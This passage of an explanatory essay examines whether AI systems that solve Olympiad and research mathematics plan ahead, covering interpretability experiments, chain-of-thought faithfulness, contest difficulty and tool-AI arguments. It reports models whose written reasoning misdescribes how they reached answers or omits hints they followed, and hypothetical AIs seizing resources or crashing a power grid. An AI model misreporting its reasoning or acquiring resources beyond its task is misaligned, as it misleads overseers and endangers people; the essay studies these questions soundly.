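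*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation must cause a particular word to appear later, and it must shape the words in between so that this word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires that the representation affect the words leading up to the planned one. In Hanna and Ameisen's easiest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent "accountant". The largest of five Qwen3 models (14 billion parameters) correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of cases, while the two smallest always wrote "a". When models got it wrong, multiplying the activity of their "accountant" features by five made "an" much more likely.

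The same models did little planning in couplets. Steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new lines didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the old lines had. The models mostly began the second line without a definite ending and retrieved the rhyme near the end. This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' result, possibly because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which could produce the rhyme regardless of the rest of the line, whereas Maar and colleagues had the model fill in the word from the line alone.

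*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the result least favourable to planning, from tests on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Steering towards a rhyme had an effect only right before the rhyming word. When Jacopin inserted a word's feature at the line break, that word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from another poem changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four when he left them alone. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes Anthropic's result, because his models were far smaller and he had to identify features by a different method.

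Whether a model looks ahead thus depends on its family and the task as well as its size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training matters too. In ordinary pretraining, a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake and may lose the reward. If they are right, the reinforcement learning behind the Olympiad results would favour lookahead more than pretraining does, but nobody has shown this for proofs.

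### How far ahead in a calculation

Work on mathematical reasoning has found only short lookahead so far. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer at every point in its chain of thought. They used 12 kinds of task, including school mathematics and AIME problems. They studied two Qwen models, one of which they had trained on these tasks.

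One task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Just before the model counted the last digit, the probe's predictions were still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Once the count was complete, they were right more than 90% of the time. In another task, which asks whether a path connects two points, the probe could likewise predict the answer only after the model had traced the path. On easier problems, early activations roughly indicated the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching.

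But a model could plan a calculation without knowing its result. Someone who decides to prove a claim by induction has chosen an approach without knowing what the algebra in the induction step will look like. Counting digits also involves no choice of approach. So the experiment is good evidence that the text isn't just a write-up of an answer the network had from the start, but weaker evidence about whether the network chooses an approach in advance.

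Two other findings suggest that activations hold information about more than the next word. Anthropic reports that when Claude works on a multi-step mathematics problem, a method for reading its activations finds the intermediate steps in the right order, even though they appear nowhere in the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tasks such as finding a path, models keep some information about correct continuations they don't write. A planner needs both intermediate results and alternatives, but neither finding shows that a model compares the alternatives and acts on the comparison.

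### When the text is not the computation

A model's chain of thought may not describe how it reached its answer, which is the main objection to using the text as evidence of planning. Anthropic's researchers found a simple example when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

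A model may also make a choice before it starts to reason in text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that models deciding whether to use a tool encode the decision before the chain of thought begins, and that altering this encoding changes the reasoning that follows. The written reasoning may then justify a choice the network had already made. Maar and colleagues point out that this is itself a kind of lookahead, since the network represents the conclusion early and writes towards it.

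Researchers often test faithfulness, or how well a model's written reasoning matches the actual causes of its answer, by adding a hint to a question. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether it mentions the remark. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares the hints that models acknowledge in their chain of thought with those they acknowledge in the answer that users see. The gap was largest in three of the models.

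| Model | Hint acknowledged in chain of thought | Hint acknowledged in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

For these models, the chain of thought is much more informative than the answer, but OpenAI published its model's Olympiad proofs without the chains of thought.

The rates depend a good deal on how the reasoning is judged. Over all the models in *Lie to Me*, one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another method rated 82.6%. They disagreed most over hints that invite the model to agree with the user. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might follow the professor's remark because it made one line of argument look more promising, and then report that argument accurately.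 The text would be incomplete, but its steps would still have contributed to the answer.

### Text as working memory

A model can usually answer questions with hints without reasoning in text, so the text it writes may not contribute to the answer. Long proofs are different because a network does a limited amount of computation for each token. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them later. For example, Xu and colleagues' models did little better than guessing when they had to answer the digit and path questions directly, without a chain of thought.

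The same should hold for an Olympiad proof that states a lemma on page two and uses it on page nine. If a model can't find the proof without writing out its working, at least some of that working must help it find the proof. The objection is therefore weaker against calculations and lemmas than against comments on them, such as the "seems hard" that OpenAI's 2025 model wrote while working on Problem 6.

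Text that a model needs to reach its answer does not have to contain a plan. The model needs the running count in the digit task, for example, but it only has to follow a fixed procedure. Training can also make a written search harder to read. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen stopped writing down its judgement of each attempt, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but it still searched, trying one combination after another until it reached the target.

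### The gold-level systems

None of these experiments examined the activations of the systems with which OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in 2025. Outsiders can't run such tests without access to the network itself, and neither company's account of its result includes one. The closest case is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from the company whose DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the 2025 problems, but *Lie to Me* examined the model's text, not its activations. Larger models look further ahead in some of the rhyme experiments, so a gold-level system may well too. The experiments can't establish this, because they used couplets and models with at most 70 billion parameters.

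A direct test of planning could be based on Google DeepMind's proof of Problem 2 from the 2025 Olympiad. The proof introduces a point V and shows only in its last step that the required line is tangent to the circle at V. A researcher could look for a representation of that fact when the model first comes up with V in its chain of thought, alter the representation, and see whether the model introduces a different point. The final proof would be unsuitable for this test because, by the time the model wrote it, the model could have read V's purpose in its chain of thought without planning ahead.

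## What the successes and failures show about solving hard problems

Outsiders can't examine the networks behind the gold results, so they have to infer how these systems solve hard problems from which problems the systems solve. A successful system may have applied a technique it already knew, tried so many steps that some worked, practised on related problems, caught its own mistakes, or found a new idea. Several of these can contribute to one proof, but each explanation predicts different results.

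### What each explanation predicts

If known techniques are enough, a system should do well wherever the standard approach works, even if the proof is long. Problem 3 of the 2025 Olympiad fits this pattern. Its condition holds for every pair of positive integers, so a trained contestant will substitute particular values, then primes, and both companies' models did the same. In the extreme case, the system has already seen the problem. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found strong signs that most leading models had trained on the 2024 AIME problems, so they test models on newly released contests.

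If wide search explains the successes, more attempts should keep helping, and a crude source of suggestions should do almost as well as a good one. Olympiad geometry nearly fits this explanation, since random points with a fast engine matched the first AlphaGeometry. Nemotron's search on Problem 3 in 2026 is evidence against it, because more time didn't lead to a better proof.

Practice on related problems should help a system solve problems it previously failed, without a longer search. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, quotes Arthur Engel's remark that a problem "changes from impossible to trivial if a related problem was solved in training". AlphaProof's results in undergraduate linear algebra fit this. Training on variants of the problems raised its solve rate after longer search had barely changed it, but the training runs also used far more computing.

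Reliable checking should help a lot on problems where the model sometimes writes a correct proof, but not where it never does. Huang and Yang's loop greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a university contest but never solved Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad. Balunovic and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests that ask only for final answers, whereas no model they tested reached 40% on the 2025 Olympiad, where graders read the whole proof. Checking may explain part of this gap, but the Olympiad problems are also harder, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

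A new idea is the hardest explanation to establish, because someone has to show that the other four don't suffice. The number ab + 1 is an obvious candidate for a solver who wants to apply Euler's theorem to both a and b, so AlphaProof's use of it in 2024 may be less inventive than it looks.

### Burnham's argument about 2025

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that we learned little from the 2025 contest about what AI can do, because five of the problems were too easy and the sixth was too hard. He relies on the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team.

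Chen's difficulty scale goes from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, though few problems exceed 50. Problems rated 5 are the easiest ones suitable for the Olympiad. Students from the ten strongest countries should solve a 15 comfortably, but might conceivably start to struggle at 25. No country should get full marks on a 40. A 50 is "brutal", and perhaps fewer than five students will solve it. Chen assumes that students know the standard theorems, and he counts tedious details as part of the difficulty, so a long but routine calculation can get a high rating.

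| 2025 problem | Subject | Rating | Burnham's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | combinatorics and geometry | 5 | one insight solves it |
| 2 | geometry | 20 | a long grind |
| 3 | number theory | 25 | the obvious approach works |
| 4 | number theory | 15 | straightforward case analysis |
| 5 | algebra | 15 | the obvious approach works |
| 6 | combinatorics | 50 | requires creativity and abstraction |

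An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had no problem with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50. In Chen's ratings for 2000 to 2024, only 2001 has five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two problems are rated 50.

Burnham compares the five solved problems with what AI could already do. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, solved Problem 3 in one of four attempts and came fairly close on Problems 4 and 5, though each attempt involved choosing among 32 solutions. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 a year earlier. The language models of 2025 had no chance to match that, because the only problem harder than the five they solved was much harder. Burnham does credit the gold systems with reliability, since each submitted one proof per problem and none of the five had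 a logical gap.

A later test by Epoch AI supports his view of where the limit was. The public version of Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each of two 2024 problems, one rated 35 and the other 40. But this version was weaker than the one that won gold, and ten failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 25% chance per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

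The weak point of Burnham's argument is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 had the lowest rating, yet Epoch AI notes that no public model solved it in MathArena's tests. Burnham guesses that the gold systems only needed more thinking time to find a workaround in algebra. That may be right, but then a low rating can't show that a problem required nothing new from a machine.

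In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (2024) complains that students argue endlessly over the MOHS difficulty ratings, and suggests asking instead which step of a problem is hardest. That question is also better for AI systems, because a machine may do a long calculation easily but struggle with a simple picture.

### Harder problems in 2026

Students' scores give a rough idea of how hard the 2026 problems were. The table uses the IMO's figures to compare the United States, which came second, with a team that came 57th. Each team of six could earn 42 points per problem.

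| 2026 problem | Subject | United States | 57th-placed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | number theory | 42 | 38 |
| 2 | geometry | 28 | 4 |
| 3 | combinatorics | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | combinatorics and geometry | 42 | 38 |
| 5 | algebra | 38 | 12 |
| 6 | number theory | 30 | 1 |

Problems 2, 3 and 6 gave even a very strong team trouble, so they probably rate 25 or above by Chen's definitions. But they weren't brutal, since the seven students with perfect scores solved all three and two more members of the United States team solved Problem 6. The contest therefore seems to have had problems in the range that was missing in 2025.

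Chen warns against reading difficulty ratings directly from scores, because a hard second problem leaves students less time for the third. In 2017, students averaged 0.042 out of seven on Problem 3 and 2.304 on Problem 2, but he gave both problems a difficulty rating of 40. Problem 3 in 2026 also followed a hard Problem 2, so it may have been easier than its scores suggest.

Burnham's criticism of the 2025 contest still holds, but the capability he couldn't see then was evident a year later, when Claude Opus 5 solved all six problems without a harness. The weaker systems were more informative because they failed on some of the harder problems. Nemotron solved Problem 2 but earned only one point on Problem 3, although the American students found the two about equally hard. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a problem the strongest models could solve, which is the opposite fault from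 that of Problem 6 in 2025.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only after the model has produced one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or just raises the chance that the model produces solutions it could already find.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

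If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of 256 independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁵⁶.

| Number of problems | Chance per attempt before training | Chance per attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Training raises the average success rate with one attempt per problem from 18.6% to 48.6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the rate is about 90% both before and after training. Over that many attempts, the six easier problems were already almost certain to be solved, the three rarely solved problems go from a 2% chance per attempt to over 99%, and the last problem remains impossible. If training also reduced the chance of solving one of the three rare problems to 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the success rate with 256 attempts would fall to about 80%, even though the model would look much better in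 ordinary use.

Tests that check only final answers can overstate the original model's ability. The AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the successes on hard problems and found valid solutions, so guessing doesn't explain all of them. Guessing would hardly matter for Olympiad proofs, because a model can't guess a whole proof.

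Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that such experiments had stopped training too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some mathematics tests, success over many attempts stayed the same or fell, so the two results are compatible. Training may have less to add in a field where the model already performs well.

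The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, it will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, and a researcher would probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. The distinction between gaining an ability and becoming more reliable is even less useful for long proofs. If a proof needs ten steps and the model has a 30% chance of finding each one, it will write the complete proof about six times in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 80%, it will succeed in about one attempt in nine. For practical purposes, the model has gained a new ability, even though it could already find each step.

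Nemotron's supervised checkpoint produced accepted proofs for several problems that its reinforcement learning checkpoint failed to solve even with twice as many attempts. This fits the idea that training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but the checkpoints were trained on different data, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

### Why combinatorics is harder than algebra

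Combinatorics is the weak subject for AI systems with very different designs. With its largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 73% of algebra problems but only 20% of combinatorics problems. Seed-Prover and Deep Think also did worse in combinatorics than in algebra.

AlphaProof does worse in combinatorics than in algebra partly because the Olympiad's combinatorics problems are harder for everyone. In Chen's ratings for 2000 to 2024, they average about 30, compared with 24 for algebra and 20 for number theory. But this difference in difficulty can't explain the whole gap. About 60% of the algebra problems in those years are rated 25 or lower, compared with 38% of the combinatorics problems. If AlphaProof's test problems had a similar mix, it solved some of the harder algebra problems and at most about half of the easy and medium combinatorics problems.

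Two problems from Chen (2026), *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, show what makes algebra easier to formalize. Problem 5 asks for every function f from positive numbers to positive numbers such that, for all x and y,

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x f(y)).

This condition is almost a Lean statement already, and it gives a solver useful partial results. Setting x = f(t) and y = t makes the left and right sides both equal f(t), so the middle must also equal f(t), which gives f(f(t)) = 2f(t) − t. A prover can check this fact, store it and build on it.

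Problem 3 is a game about a stick of length 1. One player marks up to n points on it, then the other marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns claiming pieces, starting with the player who marked first. The goal is to find how much of the stick the first player can guarantee. To state this in Lean, someone has to define the possible moves, what a strategy is, and what it means for a strategy to guarantee a length. Chen avoids much of this by observing that both players should always take the largest remaining piece. A formal prover would have to prove that observation, unless the person writing the formal statement had already simplified the game.

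It is also hard to tell whether a solver is making progress. Chen describes a common attempt at a strategy in which the second player looks at the two longest pieces, a and b, and either halves a or cuts it into a piece of length b and a remainder. Each cut looks like progress because it leaves two equal pieces, which the players will share evenly, so the second player can set them aside and repeat.

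Chen gives an example where this strategy fails. The first player divides a stick, scaled to a length of 31, into pieces of 12.80, 6.42, 5.35, 4.34 and 2.09. With four cuts, the second player should be able to limit the first player's lead to 1. The strategy allows two choices at each cut, giving 16 possible outcomes, and the best leaves a lead of 1.01.

She can do much better by comparing groups of pieces, because 4.34 + 2.09 = 6.43 is almost the same as 6.42:

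1. Cut the 6.42 piece into 4.34 and 2.08.
2. Cut the 2.09 piece into 2.08 and 0.01.
3. Halve the 12.80 and 5.35 pieces.

Every piece now has a partner of equal length except the last 0.01, so the first player can gain at most 0.01. A standard counting argument shows that two groups with close enough total lengths always exist. The first player's n + 1 pieces form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups (including the empty one) with total lengths between 0 and 1, so two of those totals differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

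A solver who has the idea of comparing groups can finish this half of the proof with a known technique. Without that idea, perfecting the earlier strategy doesn't help, though a judge may well score the unfinished attempt highly. This might be why the weaker models in the AutoFyn tests all failed to solve the problem, as did Nemotron despite repeated revisions. Opus 5 solved it in all four attempts, so the idea wasn't rare for that model, though it may have learned the idea from similar problems.

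### Evidence from research mathematics

Research is a better test than contests of whether AI can go beyond known techniques. Liu points out that a contest has a fixed syllabus, a large archive of past problems and a guarantee that every problem has a solution. A research problem may have no solution within reach of existing methods, and one wrong lemma can waste all the work built on it.

The share of attempted problems that a system solves is more informative than a list of its successes. According to Liu, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia autonomously solved four of 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 0.6%. It did much better on ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians took from their current research, and a majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions. An internal OpenAI model solved about five of the ten. These rates depend heavily on the choice of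 problems, since the lemmas were small parts of larger projects, while the Erdős problems were not guaranteed to have a manageable proof.

Some of these successes required only contest skills. GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January 2026, but one had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team, and Liu describes another as minor and solvable with known methods.

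Other results depend on finding an object that is easy to check. In August 2026, three researchers assisted by Claude announced the first known Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Anyone can check the grid by comparing its rows. This is combinatorics too, so AI does not always struggle with the subject. It helps when a program can check a proposed answer directly, which isn't possible for a strategy that must work against every opponent.

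The best evidence that a model can have a new idea is a May 2026 result about unit distances. Erdős conjectured that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs at distance exactly 1, or at most n¹⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾. An internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because the method was so unexpected. The tools already existed, but using them on this problem was new. Contest results are much weaker evidence of this ability, because organisers choose problems that school mathematics can solve.

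Harnesses can still help with research problems, even though Opus 5 didn't need one for the Olympiad. In one of Liu's comparisons, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry even with expert guidance, but found one in 20 hours inside Pharos, a harness that organises agents like a research group. Liu helped develop Pharos and selected the examples, so they don't show how often a harness helps.

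Checking becomes harder as the number of results grows. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and colleagues ran a checking agent on eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. The largest claims are even harder to assess. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was released as a Lean formalization, reportedly 17 million lines long, with only a short explanatory note. Lean can check the steps of such a proof, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and work out which ideas, if any, are new.

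## Which design is closer to outcome-directed planning

A list of solved problems can't show how a system chose its steps, so this section applies the four tests for planning to each system's design: whether it represents alternatives, predicts their results, judges those results against its goal, and acts on that judgement. The table covers AlphaProof, a single chain of thought at Olympiad level, and a harness that generates, checks and revises written proofs (Nemotron's search is the example). "Built in" means that the program guarantees the property, "observed" that people have seen it in the system's output, "inferred" that only indirect evidence supports it, and "unknown" that the published evidence doesn't settle it.

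| Test | AlphaProof | Single chain of thought | Generate-check-revise harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents alternatives | built in: several tactics for each position | inferred: smaller models write out approaches and drop them | built in: hundreds of proofs per problem |
| Predicts their results | built in: Lean returns the new goals, and the network estimates the steps left | unknown | inferred: it revises the highest-ranked proofs, as if rank predicted success |
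| Judges results against the goal | built in: fewer steps to a finished proof is better | observed: remarks such as "seems hard" | built in: judges score each proof for correctness |
| Acts on the judgement | built in: promising branches get more of the search | unknown | built in: scores decide which proofs it revises and submits |

AlphaProof is the clearest planner of the three, partly because its search is easy to inspect. A description of that search shows that it compares predicted results. A language model could do the same in its activations without leaving a trace in its proofs, so "unknown" isn't evidence that it doesn't plan.

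The harness is weak on prediction because it evaluates proofs that already exist. NVIDIA's failed experiment with quick triage suggests that a draft's early scores poorly predict how good it can become after revision. Some harnesses do more, such as AutoFyn, which can reject a plan before any agent writes the proof. *Aristotle* combines planned lemmas with a formal search, so one system can contain several of these designs.

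### AlphaProof's predictions and their limit

A prover can search without predicting much. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a common recipe: a trained policy proposes tactics, and a search program backtracks when one fails. AlphaProof adds an AlphaZero-style value network, so it can leave a branch that hasn't failed but looks long. Swapping the network's value estimates between two tactics that the policy rates equally would reverse the search's preference, which is the change the fourth test looks for. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the visit counts at the end of a search give a better policy than the network's initial one because looking ahead refines it.

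AlphaProof's successes may owe less to planning than its design suggests. With two TPU-minutes per problem, it solved about three-fifths as many past algebra problems as it did with the most compute it was given. The network's first suggestions on those problems must have been nearly good enough, and a program that planned less might have solved them too.

The more serious limit is that AlphaProof's predictions concern only proof states. For the traveller who has to reach a station by nine, someone could write the road map and travel times in Lean and ask AlphaProof to prove that some route arrives on time. AlphaProof would look for a route and prove that it works on that map. If a lorry then overturned on the hill road, the traveller would miss her train even though the theorem was still true.

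AlphaProof's search has no representation of a world apart from its model, so it cannot check whether the model is out of date. A planner acting in the world has to notice when its predictions are wrong and correct them. AlphaProof has not needed to learn this, because Lean always correctly computes which goals remain after a tactic. AlphaProof can misjudge how long a branch will take, but that only wastes computing time.

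### What a reward for correct proofs can teach

The case for language models is based on their training. If developers reward a model only for correct proofs of hard and varied problems, training will strengthen whatever habits produce those proofs. These could include setting subgoals, checking work and trying again after a failure.

Persistence is the easiest to quantify. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working. A model that stops after one approach earns the reward 20% of the time. A model that recognises a failed approach and tries up to five earns it 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the time. Nobody has to program this persistence, because the persistent model already earns the reward more than three times as often.

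According to this argument, a general procedure for finding steps towards a goal will receive more reward than any stock of ready answers if there are enough varied problems. The Countdown experiments support only part of this, because reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but not the two behaviours that depend on prediction. The result might be different for long proofs, where trial and error takes much more work, but nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on Olympiad proofs.

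Outcome rewards also arrive more slowly as tasks get longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI told Sequoia Capital that evaluating a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours. The same delay would apply to each reward in training. If training for success produces planners, it will presumably do so first on tasks that can be finished within hours, such as Olympiad problems, and later on projects that take months.

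The other argument for language models is their range. Brown's colleague Alexander Wei said in the same interview that people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalize. A habit like testing a claim on small cases could carry over from a proof to a computer program or an experiment, whereas AlphaProof's value estimates apply only within Lean. Language models are therefore more relevant to planning in general, even though AlphaProof passes more of the tests. Brown expects general models to work well with narrow systems for formal mathematics, and he did not conclude that informal proof has overtaken formal verification.

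### Learned patterns as a rival explanation

A model could also produce these proofs without planning. It may have learned from a huge number of examples which step usually comes next in a given situation, and it may write one such step after another without comparing where different steps would lead. The obvious substitutions in Problem 3 of the 2025 contest could be such steps. Even "seems hard" could be a phrase the model learned to write before changing its approach.

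Some experiments on smaller models fit this reading. Several models wrote the ends of their couplets without planning them in advance, and probes could not predict the result of a digit count until the model had finished counting.

No stored sequence of steps fits a new problem exactly, and in a long proof a plausible step can easily lead nowhere. If a proof had 30 steps and each had a 95% chance of being right, a model that never corrected itself would finish only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of its proofs. Claude Opus 5 apparently finished all 24 of its proofs in 2026. Either its steps are far more reliable than that, or it detects and repairs bad ones. Repair requires judgement, but not necessarily prediction, because a model can detect an error after making it. The result therefore counts against the idea that the model never corrects itself, but trial and error could still explain it.

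A behaviour can also be both a learned pattern and planning. A driver who checks the traffic report every morning before choosing a road does so out of habit, but she is still planning. Similarly, training could give a model the habit of comparing two approaches before it picks one. Knowing that the behaviour is learned therefore doesn't show whether it is planning. To test that, someone would have to change what the model expects from an approach and see whether its choice changes.

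### Tool AI and the planner inside it

The dispute over tool AI was about whether a system that only gives advice avoids the dangers of one that acts. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting this distinction. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but has no "utility" to maximize.

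Karnofsky had also sketched a far more capable adviser as a short program. It goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it by what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score. This program passes all four tests for planning if its report counts as its action. So Karnofsky's tool and an agent both need a planner, but they differ in who carries out the plan.

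Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, made this similarity the first of his four points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, wrote that the insides of the two kinds of system "would look a lot more similar than the outsides". He also pointed out that no program can go through all possible actions. A route finder would more likely use a method such as weighted A*, which ranks each partial route n by

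f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n),

where g is the cost so far, h an estimate of the cost still to come, and w a weight of at least 1. If h never overestimates, the route it finds costs at most w times as much as the best one. A higher weight usually makes the search faster but loosens this guarantee.

For many problems, the main difficulty is finding a good h, the estimate of the distance to the goal. Anyone can work out exactly what a series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but there is no perfect measure of how far one position is from another. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. AlphaProof's network has to estimate the distance to a proof, which is difficult in the same way.

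Yudkowsky listed four parts that Karnofsky's sketch left unexplained. In AlphaProof's 2024 run, most of them came from elsewhere:

- **Understanding what the user wants.** People translated the problems into Lean.
- **A model of the world.** Lean computed the consequences of each tactic.
- **A planner that doesn't try everything.** This was AlphaProof's network and tree search.
- **An explanation of the plan.** Members of the team added comments to the proofs by hand.

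The cases support Yudkowsky's view that stating the goal is a problem in its own right. When the Magenta researchers removed the judge that compares the Lean statement with the original problem, five of the system's 11 verified answers were wrong because the prover had proved a Lean statement that didn't match the original problem.

The olympiad results give less support to the idea that builders must design a planner as a separate part. Opus 5 read the problems in ordinary language and wrote proofs that people could follow, and no program around it did the planning. Yudkowsky could answer that training had built the planner inside the network. That may be true, but correct proofs can't confirm it, because a network without a planner might write the same proofs.

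Yudkowsky also mentioned theorem provers that followed a route people suggested for the proof. In Aristotle, a language model suggests the route instead.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski separates two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process tries options from an explicit set, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. In control, a system gets one path, and every step on it counts. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control, because it can't fly a second trajectory and compare the two. A chess program does both, because it plays one real game but chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations.

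AlphaProof comes close to pure selection because abandoning a branch leaves the theorem unchanged, and the program never has to commit to a tactic as it would to a move in a real game. However, the computing time spent on a branch can't be recovered, so Demski counts the choice of what to evaluate next as a control problem inside the search. AlphaProof handles this problem with its exploration formula, which determines when to revisit a less promising tactic.

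Demski also observes that the easier it is to evaluate an option, the less control a system needs. In Olympiad geometry, adding points at random solved as many problems as the first AlphaGeometry when paired with an engine that finishes its deductions in seconds. The traveller can't test roads this way. An Olympiad result is therefore better evidence about selection than about control, and most action in the world requires control.

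In a chain of thought, the model writes a single sequence of text but may still select among ideas. It can't take back a token, though it can write that an approach has failed and start another, which uses up part of its token limit.

A system that fails the tests for planning can still be powerful. Demski's missile, for example, may track its target with a simple model, steer by a formula, and hit the target without comparing any alternatives. A language model that works from learned patterns could be a controller of this kind, strongly directed at correct proofs without planning in the sense used here. Demski argues against dismissing such systems just because they contain no search.

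Demski's distinction between selection and control is weak in that it depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Reinforcement learning selects among many attempts, and the model it produces may then act as a controller. Demski gives no formal definition and admits to being "somewhat confused" about the issue. For the proof systems, the distinction is most useful as a reminder to say which part does the selecting.

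### The case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI can take the form of many services, each with a task limited in scope and duration. A system with such a task gains nothing from preserving itself or acquiring resources, because its work is soon over. Theorem provers are among his examples of intelligent systems that are neither agents nor situated in an environment.

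Drexler repeats a counterexample from Marvin Minsky, in which a system could pursue even the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. In response, Drexler proposes limiting the task and penalizing resource use. An Olympiad run comes close to this, with one theorem, fixed hardware and a deadline. AlphaProof therefore supports him. It also shows that a system can plan without being an agent in the worrying sense, since it passes all four tests but its plans never extend beyond the theorem.

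Drexler also warns against treating a training reward as something the trained system wants. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, and the finished model can write a proof without receiving any reward. This weakens the inference from "developers rewarded it for correct proofs" to "it pursues correct proofs", but doesn't rule it out, because training on outcomes can still produce a network that steers towards them.

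His argument fits the gold-level language models less well. He expected developers who optimize a system for a task to remove unrelated abilities, since those use resources. He wrote that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. But OpenAI deliberately chose general techniques, and used the same training system for its Olympiad model and for an agent that carries out tasks on a computer.

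Drexler can reply that broad ability need not bring broad goals, because open-ended learning can build broad skills that developers then apply to limited tasks. But when Opus 5 wrote its proofs, the limits came from the test, which provided no tools and required only text. Another user could give the same model other tasks and more access. Drexler himself describes how a system with free use of the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid.

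Drexler also recommends checking answers with many different critics, any of which can expose a bad answer. Nemotron's rule is similar, since one low score among 16 judgments is enough to reject a proof. A proof with an invalid symmetry still passed all 16. Drexler's concern was deliberate collusion, which he would prevent by giving the critics different histories and opposing roles, but critics can also make the same mistake without colluding. Nemotron's two judging checkpoints shared much of their history, but the jury of models from three companies also gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6.

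### The bet on Olympiad gold

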